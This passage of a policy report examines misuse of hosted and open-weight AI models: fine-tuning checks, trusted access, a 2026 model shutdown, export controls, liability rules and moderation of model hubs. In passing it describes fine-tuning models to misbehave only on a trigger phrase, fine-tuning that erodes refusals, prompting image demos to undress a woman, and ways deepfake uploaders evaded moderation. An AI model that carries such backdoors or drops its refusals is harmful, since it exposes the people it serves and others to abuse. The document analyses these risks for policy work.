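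Screening training data catches obvious material, such as a file full of instructions for fraud. It works less well when individually harmless examples together teach the model to obey any request. Innocent customer-service conversations can also weaken refusals. Testing the finished model catches some of these cases, but only with the questions the provider thinks to ask. A customer could also evade these tests by training the model to behave badly only when a request contains a particular phrase.

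Testing also costs money. A harmful job can bring a provider less than $0.20, as in the experiment Gomes cites, and that doesn't pay for hours of expert testing. The provider has to automate most tests and save closer examination for large or suspicious jobs.

The third check is the most dependable because, as Ansari notes, filters that run outside the model can survive fine-tuning. Thinking Machines accepts that hosted fine-tuning allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, but considers it less risky than public weights.

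In its framework, Nvidia promises to restrict unsupervised fine-tuning of its most advanced models in its customisation service. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Nvidia 0% for evidence that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient. The measures may still work, but outsiders have only Nvidia's assurance that they will.

### Trusted access for security and biology

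Trusted-access schemes give vetted people a version of a model with fewer restrictions, so that filters meant to stop attackers don't also block defenders. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how such a scheme could vet cyber defenders. An organisation applies, and for higher levels of access it explains its plans and names the staff involved. The developer or an outside body checks the organisation's legal status and security practices, and may look into the named staff's backgrounds. Approved users log in with physical security keys. For the riskiest models, they may have to use secured terminals in a controlled building.

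These checks favour large, established organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software has no legal department and perhaps no employer in the field, yet may need the model more than a bank does. A small hospital could fail the security check because of the same weaknesses it wants help fixing. Specialist non-profits could apply on behalf of such users, though someone would have to pay for the vetting.

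A biology scheme could use similar steps and rely on a university or its biosafety committee to confirm a researcher's project. But the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's example would pass most of these checks, with real training and a real laboratory. The provider would still need to monitor approved users, and might reasonably watch them more closely than other users because it blocks fewer of their requests.

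### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A connection's apparent location does not reveal citizenship. Under the order, an American in Paris could have kept access but a French engineer in Boston could not. To comply without a full shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to see identity documents from its users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It would also have needed to know who was using every app built on the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude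 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners.

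Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

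Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The order did lead to stronger safeguards and promises of earlier government access to new models. But the government could have asked for the classifier without a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic says the original letter gave no details of the security concern.

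### Export controls after publication

The order was possible because Anthropic could switch the models off. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints." A chokepoint is a place where a few companies control something many people need.

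A model's weights stop being a point of control once people have copied them. The machines that run the largest models are a better one, because a government can regulate chip makers and cloud companies. This would do little about small models that run on a home computer. A government could also act on a developer before publication, when the weights can still be withheld.

The Biden administration's planned controls on model weights covered only closed models, according to an article in Just Security, and the Trump administration dropped the plan in 2025. The article argues that controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should choose how each model is released according to its risk. Controls on weights also pose a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech,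 but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

An American ban would also leave Chinese models available to criminals. An article in Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the argument that gun control leaves only outlaws with guns. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a ban that law-abiding hosts obeyed would make large models harder to use. But unlike guns, models can be copied for free. A ban would be more effective if China acted too, and in July 2026 both governments signalled plans to restrict open-weight models, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026).

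### Privacy, exclusion and displacement

Anthropic admits that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers." Deleting the data sooner would protect confidential material but leave investigators less data to examine. Even 30 days of data covers only a small part of a campaign that lasts as long as the Iranian one. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than overseeing how a company trains a model, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

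Country bans mostly affect people who obey them. The operators behind Dark Clark could use ChatGPT even though a Russian student without a VPN cannot. Bans are therefore weak evidence that dangerous people are staying out, though they make access somewhat harder and give the provider a reason to close an account.

Strict policing may also drive abusers to downloadable models, though the October cases suggest that this does not always happen. Both groups hid their location to use ChatGPT when they could have downloaded a free model. Convenience and quality seem to keep some abusers on hosted services, where they can be caught, but there is no way to count those who have already left.

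Honest customers have reasons to leave too. Lawfare reports that Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and promoted it as a model that any business in any country could download and run. Zhipu must have prepared the model earlier, but the shutdown gave it a timely example for its sales pitch. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give departing businesses a better option, though criminals could still choose a less safe model.

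Providers can reduce this second kind of displacement themselves. Quick verification for companies under attack, for example, might have kept Hugging Face on a hosted service during its break-in. But Anthropic's June classifier blocks more routine debugging, which gives programmers with no interest in hacking another reason to download a model.

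## Liability when an outside user causes harm

Some users hurt people even though providers ban abusers and licences forbid abuse, and the victims then need compensation. An invented case shows who might owe what. Alder, a developer, publishes the weights of a language model free of charge under the MIT licence. Birch, a software firm, fine-tunes the model to answer IT-support questions and sells the result as an app. Birch tests the app only on IT questions, so it doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. Cole, a subscriber, gets the app to write ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, and uses it to attack a clinic. The clinic's systems go down for two days. Dana, a patient, gets her treatment too late and suffers a permanent injury that costs her $3 million.

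Cole clearly owes Dana the full amount but has only $20,000. She will get the rest only if she has a claim against Birch or Alder.

### What contracts can settle

The MIT licence disclaims all warranties and liability, so Alder has promised Birch nothing about how the model behaves. Most large open-weight developers do the same. In 虎嗅网's *最高院出台新规* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting found similar disclaimers in the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B uses Apache 2.0, under which a firm that sells its own customers a warranty does so at its own risk and must also protect the model's contributors from any resulting claims.

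If Birch had used a hosted model, it would have accepted the provider's API terms. These commonly cap damages at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and owes a victim $3 million could then recover at most $60,000 from the provider.

API terms may also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses if an outsider sues. Cooley warns that companies running open weights themselves may have no indemnity from the developer for copyright claims or for harmful and inaccurate answers. A company that hosts open models for others may offer some protection.

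None of these terms bind Dana, because she never agreed to them. Contracts only determine how Alder and Birch share the loss. If a court held both liable and Dana collected everything from Birch, Birch might try to recover part of it from Alder. Alder would then cite its disclaimer.

### Negligence and the user's crime

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injury. American judges often explain reasonable care with a comparison Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would prevent on average.

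Suppose Alder could have spent $2 million on better testing and data filtering, which would have cut the chance of a $500 million harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm would have fallen from $5 million to $2.5 million. That reduction is larger than the $2 million cost, so skipping the precaution was careless. If the precaution had cut the chance only to 0.7%, expected harm would have fallen by $1.5 million, and Alder could reasonably have skipped it. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster that finely, so in court each side would bring experts with different estimates.

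When the weights are public, people can remove trained refusals, so refusals count for less in this calculation and the test may require an open developer to spend less on them. Precautions taken before publication, such as worst-case fine-tuning and staged release, are more useful.

Birch is in a weaker position. It could have repeated the safety tests after fine-tuning and run a guard model for, say, $20,000. If that had cut the chance of a $3 million injury from 1% to 0.2%, it would have reduced the expected harm by $24,000, more than the precautions cost. Birch could also see Cole's requests, while Alder could not.

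Both companies would argue that Cole's crime breaks the chain of causation between their carelessness and the injury. American courts often accept this argument when nobody could have expected the crime. They are less likely to accept it when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, a principle set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A developer that leaves out safeguards against hacking would therefore have difficulty arguing that it could not have expected hacking.

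One precedent favours developers. In 1999, a US appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of the World Trade Center against fertiliser manufacturers over the 1993 bombing. The owner argued that the manufacturers could have made their fertiliser harder to turn into a bomb. The court held that the manufacturers had no duty to guard against terrorists who mixed an ordinary, useful product with other ingredients. Alder could make a similar argument about a general-purpose model that someone else altered.

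AI developers, including Zhipu, now publish tests of how their models could be misused, whereas fertiliser manufacturers did not publish tests of how well their product worked as a bomb. Published results make misuse easier to foresee, which helps a victim prove that it was foreseeable. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against testing. Courts can remove that incentive by treating a failure to test a powerful model as careless in itself.

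Dana also has to prove which model Cole used. Birch's records may settle this, but if Cole had downloaded Alder's weights and run them at home, there might be no record. Alder could also argue that Cole would otherwise have used another model just as good. If courts accepted this marginal-risk argument from every developer, no victim could win.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law would help Dana only a little.

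### Are weights a product?

Product liability concerns the condition of the thing sold, so a victim who shows that a defective product caused an injury may not have to prove that its maker was careless. This applies only if the thing counts as a product.

American courts have traditionally reserved the term "product" for physical goods. In 1991, an appeals court held that a publisher was not liable for a mushroom guide whose errors led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be similar. Model weights resemble the book in that they are information, stored as a file of numbers, but they also resemble the charts in that people use them to get work done.

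The leading American ruling on chatbots came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to go ahead, as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point. Because the ruling concerned a finished app, it would help Dana more against Birch than against Alder, which gave away a file.

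A Chinese court reached a different conclusion about a chatbot that invented a university campus and then promised compensation if it was wrong. Li (2026) reports in *Can you sue AI for lying?* that the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to show that the company was at fault, and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court also found that the user could not reasonably have relied on the chatbot's statements as a binding promise. The finding about reliance would not be a problem for Dana, because she never relied on anything the model wrote.

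### The EU's new product rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles part of the question. It defines software as a product, including software used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. Victims do not have to prove fault. Companies cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person, so Birch's terms would not protect it even if Dana were a subscriber.

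If the attack took place in Europe and Birch launched its app after that date, Dana could claim for her injury. The clinic could not claim for its lost income, because the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death and physical injury;
- medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- loss of data that the owner does not use for work.

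Birch would count as the manufacturer of the app. Dana would have to show that the app was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is an open question whether people are entitled to expect that a support app won't write ransomware for a criminal. If the app was defective, Cole's crime would not reduce what Birch owes Dana, because a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that Dana has shown to be likely.

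Alder could avoid liability in several ways. One is that the directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect a university that published weights, but it might not protect a company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid API, since a free product can still be part of a business. It is also unclear whether weights released without their training data and code count as open-source software under the directive.

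Even without the exemption, Alder could argue that the defect came from Birch's fine-tuning. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The maker of a component is also not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. Dana's best claim is therefore against Birch, which fits the facts, but she would recover nothing if Birch went bankrupt and the exemption protected Alder.

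A second proposed directive would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law.

### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

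Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but as Cooley notes, the other two still apply. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

In May 2025, De Gregorio complained in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that it was unclear what "open-source" meant here. A strict reading that required releasing the training data would exclude Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, while a loose one might let powerful models escape scrutiny. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines focus on the licence and whether the weights are public. A licence that limits commercial use or caps the number of users does not qualify. Zhipu's security review for the largest hosts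 could disqualify GLM-5.3 from the exemption for the same reason.

The guidelines also give a rough test, under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If Alder used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, Birch would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴ to become a provider. A typical fine-tuning job might use 10²¹, two thousand times less. With a job that size, Birch would have no duties as a model provider, and even above the threshold it would have to document only its own changes.

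The threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computing a modification uses is a poor measure of its danger. The modifications that matter most for misuse, such as removing refusals or undoing a data filter, fall far below the threshold.

Breaking the AI Act leads to fines but does not in itself entitle Dana to compensation. A violation could still help her indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a defect when a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Act's details are still changing. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, lists a provisional deal in the spring between the EU's Council and Parliament to simplify the Act.

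### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

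New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law exempts open weights or lets an injured person sue for a violation. Dana could at most use a developer's published framework as evidence. If Alder had promised to run worst-case tests and then skipped them, a jury might well consider that careless.

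California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. De Gregorio argues that a broad duty of this kind burdens developers of open weights most, because they can't see or control what people do with their models, and so it implicitly favours closed models. This is a fair objection to a duty that continues after publication, but a weaker one to a duty to take care in deciding whether to publish, because the developer is still in control at that point.

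Officials in Washington have proposed both more and less liability. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework recommending that Congress override burdensome state AI laws. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, the framework also recommends that states not be allowed to penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Proskauer (2026) compares this with Section 230, which stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of what users post, though the proposed protection takes a different form.

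The framework would also let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws against AI developers and users, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negligence law is generally applicable, but a damages award against Alder for Cole's crime might also count as a penalty for a third party's conduct. Whether Dana's claim survives could depend on how Congress worded the two provisions.

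Three later drafts take different approaches.

| Draft in 2026 | Main terms | What it might mean for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| June, House of Representatives, both parties | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks; states may not target model development for three years | Would threaten laws such as SB 53, but probably not an ordinary negligence claim |
| September, Senate, both parties | Developers of the most advanced models must design them to prevent catastrophic risks; the government can block unsafe releases | Helps only if victims can sue over a breach |
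| October, House Democrat | Makes it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers | Would help most |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the June draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the draft's terms. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the September talks, held before any text was public. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers the October draft.

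American courts are hearing cases about hosted models. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) for January lists a suit by the writer Ashley St. Clair against xAI over sexual deepfakes. The suit resembles Dana's case because other people used the company's model to harm someone who had not asked for anything. The June issue reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. No court is publicly known to have held the developer of an open-weight model liable for a downstream user's crime.

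### China's guidance on open-source models

China's Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Under the Opinion, courts should require fault for liability unless a statute provides otherwise. They should consider what the developer did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. They should also consider how control differs between open and closed models.

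When a user deliberately prompts a hosted model into violating someone's rights, the user is liable. The provider becomes liable too if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time. Notifying the provider helps when a fake image keeps circulating, but it would not help Dana, who learned of the ransomware only after it had hurt her.

Under one clause on open source, a court may find a developer not liable when someone else uses its AI code modules to infringe another person's rights, if the developer provided the modules free of charge and publicly explained their functions and security risks. You argues in 虎嗅网 that the main Chinese licences would probably not qualify, because they only disclaim liability and do not explain any risks. But the clause requires a public explanation, which a developer could put in a model card instead. Zhipu's card for GLM-5.3, for example, discusses the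 model's hacking ability.

Bigger doubts remain about whether the clause would protect Alder. It refers to "部分代码模块", or "some code modules", and model weights may not count as code. Courts can also choose whether to apply it. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), published in the court's own newspaper, 人民法院报, places the clause among the rules for intellectual-property cases, so a judge might not extend it to an injured patient's claim.

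Chinese copyright cases give a better idea of how a court might treat Birch. Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) describes two disputes about platforms. In the Ultraman case, decided in December 2024, the platform was liable because it should have known that users were training infringing LoRA adapters and had not taken effective steps to prevent it. In the Medusa case in November 2025, only the user was liable. That platform had a complaints system and copyright terms in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. Just Security concludes from another Chinese ruling that modifying an open model and making money from it, both of which Birch did, each increase a company's duty of care.

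Stricter rules on publication are still only a proposal. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that a professor at Nankai University suggests registration for basic models, security reviews for frontier models, and little or no open release for models that affect national security.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Alder would pay for all the harm its weights cause, however careful it had been. In the $500 million example, the precaution and the remaining risk would together cost Alder $4.5 million on average, compared with $5 million if it skipped the precaution. It would therefore take the precaution, as it would under a well-applied negligence rule. But strict liability would also make Alder bear the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm, which negligence leaves with the victims.

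Liability could also discourage open release. Suppose publishing the weights earns Alder $3 million and benefits others by $20 million. Under negligence, Alder spends $2 million on the precaution, makes $1 million and publishes. Under strict liability it would lose $1.5 million, so it keeps the weights private, and society loses a release whose benefits exceed its total costs by $18.5 million. If Alder earned $10 million from the release, it would publish under either rule. The concern is therefore strongest for universities, non-profits and small companies, which capture little of the value they create. A commentary by 程子姣 (2026), *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, likewise predicts that blanket strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it harmed large ones.

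Victims might not be paid even under strict liability. If Alder has only $50 million, it cannot pay for a $500 million disaster. The $2 million precaution would then save Alder $250,000 on average, so Alder has little financial reason to take it. A developer abroad with no assets within the court's reach has even less reason. American victims might be unable to collect a judgment against a start-up in Beijing, for example.

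### Compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. An insurer that covered the full $500 million would charge Alder at least $5 million without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. The lower premium would give even a poor developer a reason to take the precaution, and the victims could collect from the insurer.

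Insurers would find these premiums very hard to calculate. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. The United States handles a similar problem with nuclear power by requiring plant operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if damages from an accident exceed that cover. Regulators know who those operators are, but anyone with a laptop can publish a modified AI model, and a student who uploads an adapter cannot buy $500 million of cover. An insurance requirement would have to apply only to highly capable models, and it would still miss foreign developers unless it also applied to the companies that host their models.

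### A safe harbour for careful developers

De Gregorio suggests protecting developers from liability if they follow best practice in testing, documentation and release. Alder would know in advance what it had to do, and the cost of a mistake would no longer threaten the company, which makes this the most attractive proposal for small open developers. It would also stop penalizing honest testing, since a developer that found and disclosed a danger would be safer in court than one that never tested for it.

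A safe harbour is only as good as the standard developers must meet. Tse and colleagues found no agreed risk thresholds for open-weight models, so a legislature that created a safe harbour now would probably have to base it on procedures. A developer could then complete every test, publish a dangerous model and owe nothing. To prevent this, the standard would have to include some test results that rule out release, and someone other than the developers would have to update it. Even then, Dana would get nothing from Alder if Alder had complied. A weaker safe harbour would treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and let Dana try to prove otherwise, but it would give Alder less certainty.

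### Liability for deployers

Making deployers liable would put the cost on Birch, which chose the use, took the customers' money, could see their requests and could have fixed the problem cheaply. Alder could keep publishing weights without worrying about every product built on them. The EU's product liability rules already tend toward this approach when the original software is non-commercial.

But Birch knows less than Alder about what the model learned in training. If only deployers pay, developers have less reason to look for hidden dangers or to hold back a model that nobody could deploy safely. Birch would also need enough money or insurance to cover the loss, since it may lack the indemnity that Cooley warns can be missing and have nobody to share the loss with. Deployer liability fails completely when Cole runs the weights at home, because Cole is then both the criminal and the deployer.

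| Proposal | Would Alder still publish? | Does Dana get paid if Cole used Birch's app? | And if Cole ran the weights at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict developer liability | Only if it earns enough from the release | Yes, up to Alder's assets, unless the law blames Birch's changes | Yes, if she can prove which model Cole used and can collect |
| The same, with compulsory insurance | Only if it can get cover at a price it can afford | Yes, up to the policy limit | Yes, if she can prove which model Cole used |
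| Safe harbour | Yes, if the standard is affordable | Only by Birch, if Alder complied | No, if Alder complied |
| Deployer liability | Yes | Yes, up to Birch's assets and insurance | No |

Open weights differ most from hosted models in the last column, and none of the four proposals deals with it well. Making deployers liable, and requiring commercial ones to carry insurance, would cover the first version of Dana's case without much effect on publication. Developers would remain liable for careless release decisions, which they alone control. For victims of people like Cole who run weights at home, a compensation fund would be more reliable than a lawsuit. If 1,000 companies that host or sell access to large models each paid $10,000 a year, the fund could compensate three people with Dana's losses every year, without requiring them to prove which model the criminal had used. A $500 million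 disaster would quickly exhaust the fund, so governments would still have to decide in advance how much of that loss taxpayers should bear.

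## Moderating what the community uploads

People who run altered models at home often get them from a hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The hub can't delete copies they have already downloaded, but it can refuse a harmful file or remove it before more people find it. According to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, Hugging Face held over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces" (demos that run a model in a web browser) in July 2026. No company could check all of these by hand.

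### What people upload

Most contributions build on somebody else's model. On Civitai, which specialises in image generators, 94% of the items published by January 2025 were adapters (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*). People also share full derivatives, training datasets, and Spaces. Newer marketplaces offer plug-ins for agents, which contain instructions and code for a task such as managing a calendar.

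Some contributors upload tools for harming other people, such as an adapter that makes fake nude pictures of a particular woman. Others upload files that attack whoever downloads them, for example by stealing passwords. The second kind is easier to police because the person who downloads the file is the victim and wants the hub to block it. Someone who downloads a deepfake adapter wants it to stay available, and the woman in the pictures may never learn that it exists.

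Hubs have much the same tools against both.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upload rules | The hub lists what it forbids | Uploaders can disguise what a file is for |
| File scanning | Software looks for malicious code or known banned files | Misses new tricks and altered copies |
| Access gates | Users must accept terms or wait for approval before downloading | On Hugging Face the uploader sets the gate, and an abuser will leave it off |
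| Reports | Users or victims tell the hub about a file | Somebody has to find the file and recognise it |
| Takedown | The hub removes the file or closes the account | Copies survive elsewhere |
| Appeal | The uploader asks for a second decision | Works poorly if the hub gives no reasons |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they remove something, and all but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions.

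A hub has more control over Spaces because the model runs on its computers. The hub could screen requests and pictures, as the provider of a hosted model does. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. The researchers also prompted the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did.

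### Files that attack the person who downloads them

Pickle, an older format for storing model weights, can include instructions that a computer carries out while it loads the file. Someone who loads a model's weights may therefore run a stranger's program without knowing it.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose files contained instructions to connect the victim's computer to an outside machine. The harmful instructions came first in each file, and the rest of the file was broken. Hugging Face's scanner failed on the broken files and gave no warning, but a computer loading one would carry out the instructions before reaching the fault. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of hearing about them and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial run than a real attack.

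A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without executable code. A hub that steers people towards it removes most of this danger without having to recognise each new attack. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the model's behaviour, or against separate programs that come with a model.

Plug-ins have no equally simple remedy, because most of them need to run code or give an agent instructions. In February 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 plug-ins on ClawHub, a marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and reported that 341 were malicious, nearly all of them from one campaign. The campaign's plug-ins looked like useful tools but listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords and other data. OpenClaw's developers then arranged for an outside service to scan uploads. Scanning helps with known malware, but a plug-in that requests access to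 someone's email is harder to judge, because a legitimate email assistant would need the same access.

### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people) are a harder problem for hubs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how many publicly downloadable models were made to depict particular people.

The study first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, posted between November 2022 and December 2024, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Some of the people depicted were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted a single model, while one account had posted 975.

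Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux on the two hubs. They left out models with few downloads and judged from names and descriptions whether each of the rest depicted a real person.

| Models of real people | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Made from Stable Diffusion | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) |
| Made from Flux | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

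About 96% of these models depicted women. Making one took little effort. Some creators used as few as 20 pictures, and according to one online tutorial, the process could take 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so their study measures what people shared and downloaded rather than what they made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", and 0.2% were tagged "nude". The absence of these tags is weak evidence of how people used the other models, because Civitai's ban on explicit pictures of real people gave uploaders good reason to leave such tags off.

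Civitai's rule covered pictures on its own site but did not clearly cover models that could make them elsewhere. An uploader could illustrate an adapter with a picture of a fully dressed actress, and anyone who downloaded it could then use it to make the prohibited pictures elsewhere. The site also encouraged models of celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic describe a leaderboard for their creators and a virtual currency, Buzz, with which users could reward them. They counted 33,804 adapters that Civitai had labelled as depicting a real person. That is close to the other count, as expected, since both cover the site up to about the end of 2024.

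Civitai moderated uploads better where it had a clear ban and looked for violations itself. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for making photorealistic pictures of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models meant for child sexual abuse material.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped people from earning money from content that showed real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove all models and images of real people, including innocuous ones. Uploaders could still access their files for a short time.

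404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users had already begun to organise on Discord, where a group with hundreds of members saved models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some members shared software for copying models in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

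On Hugging Face, the copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress would not find them. People found them through a separate website, which showed what each model did, linked to the copy, and let them search by hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so Hugging Face could have used a list of Civitai's deleted models to block exact copies. Uploaders could have got around this by changing each file slightly, but they would then have had to update their own index.

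Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them, according to Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that Hugging Face executives had called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" the year before. By the time Transformer published *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, Hugging Face had removed some or all of the earlier uploaders' files, but most of their accounts still seemed to be open. A hub that deletes repeat offenders' files but leaves their accounts open will probably have to delete more files later.

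Part of the problem was an unclear rule. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause in Hugging Face's policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents. 404 Media later read the policy and found that it explicitly banned sexual content made without consent, but not models of real people. An adapter trained to reproduce a woman's face contains no sexual images, although users can generate them with it. A moderator who read the rule literally could therefore leave the adapter up.

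Similar copying has continued. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied an archive site that lists models from many hubs and publishes no content rules. Of the 8,318 harmful models they identified there, Civitai had already removed 997. The researchers traced 3,820 of the archive's files to 942 collections and only 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and few people will report a file they can't identify. But a moderation team that started with those 424 accounts could deal with thousands of files fairly quickly.

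### What later studies counted

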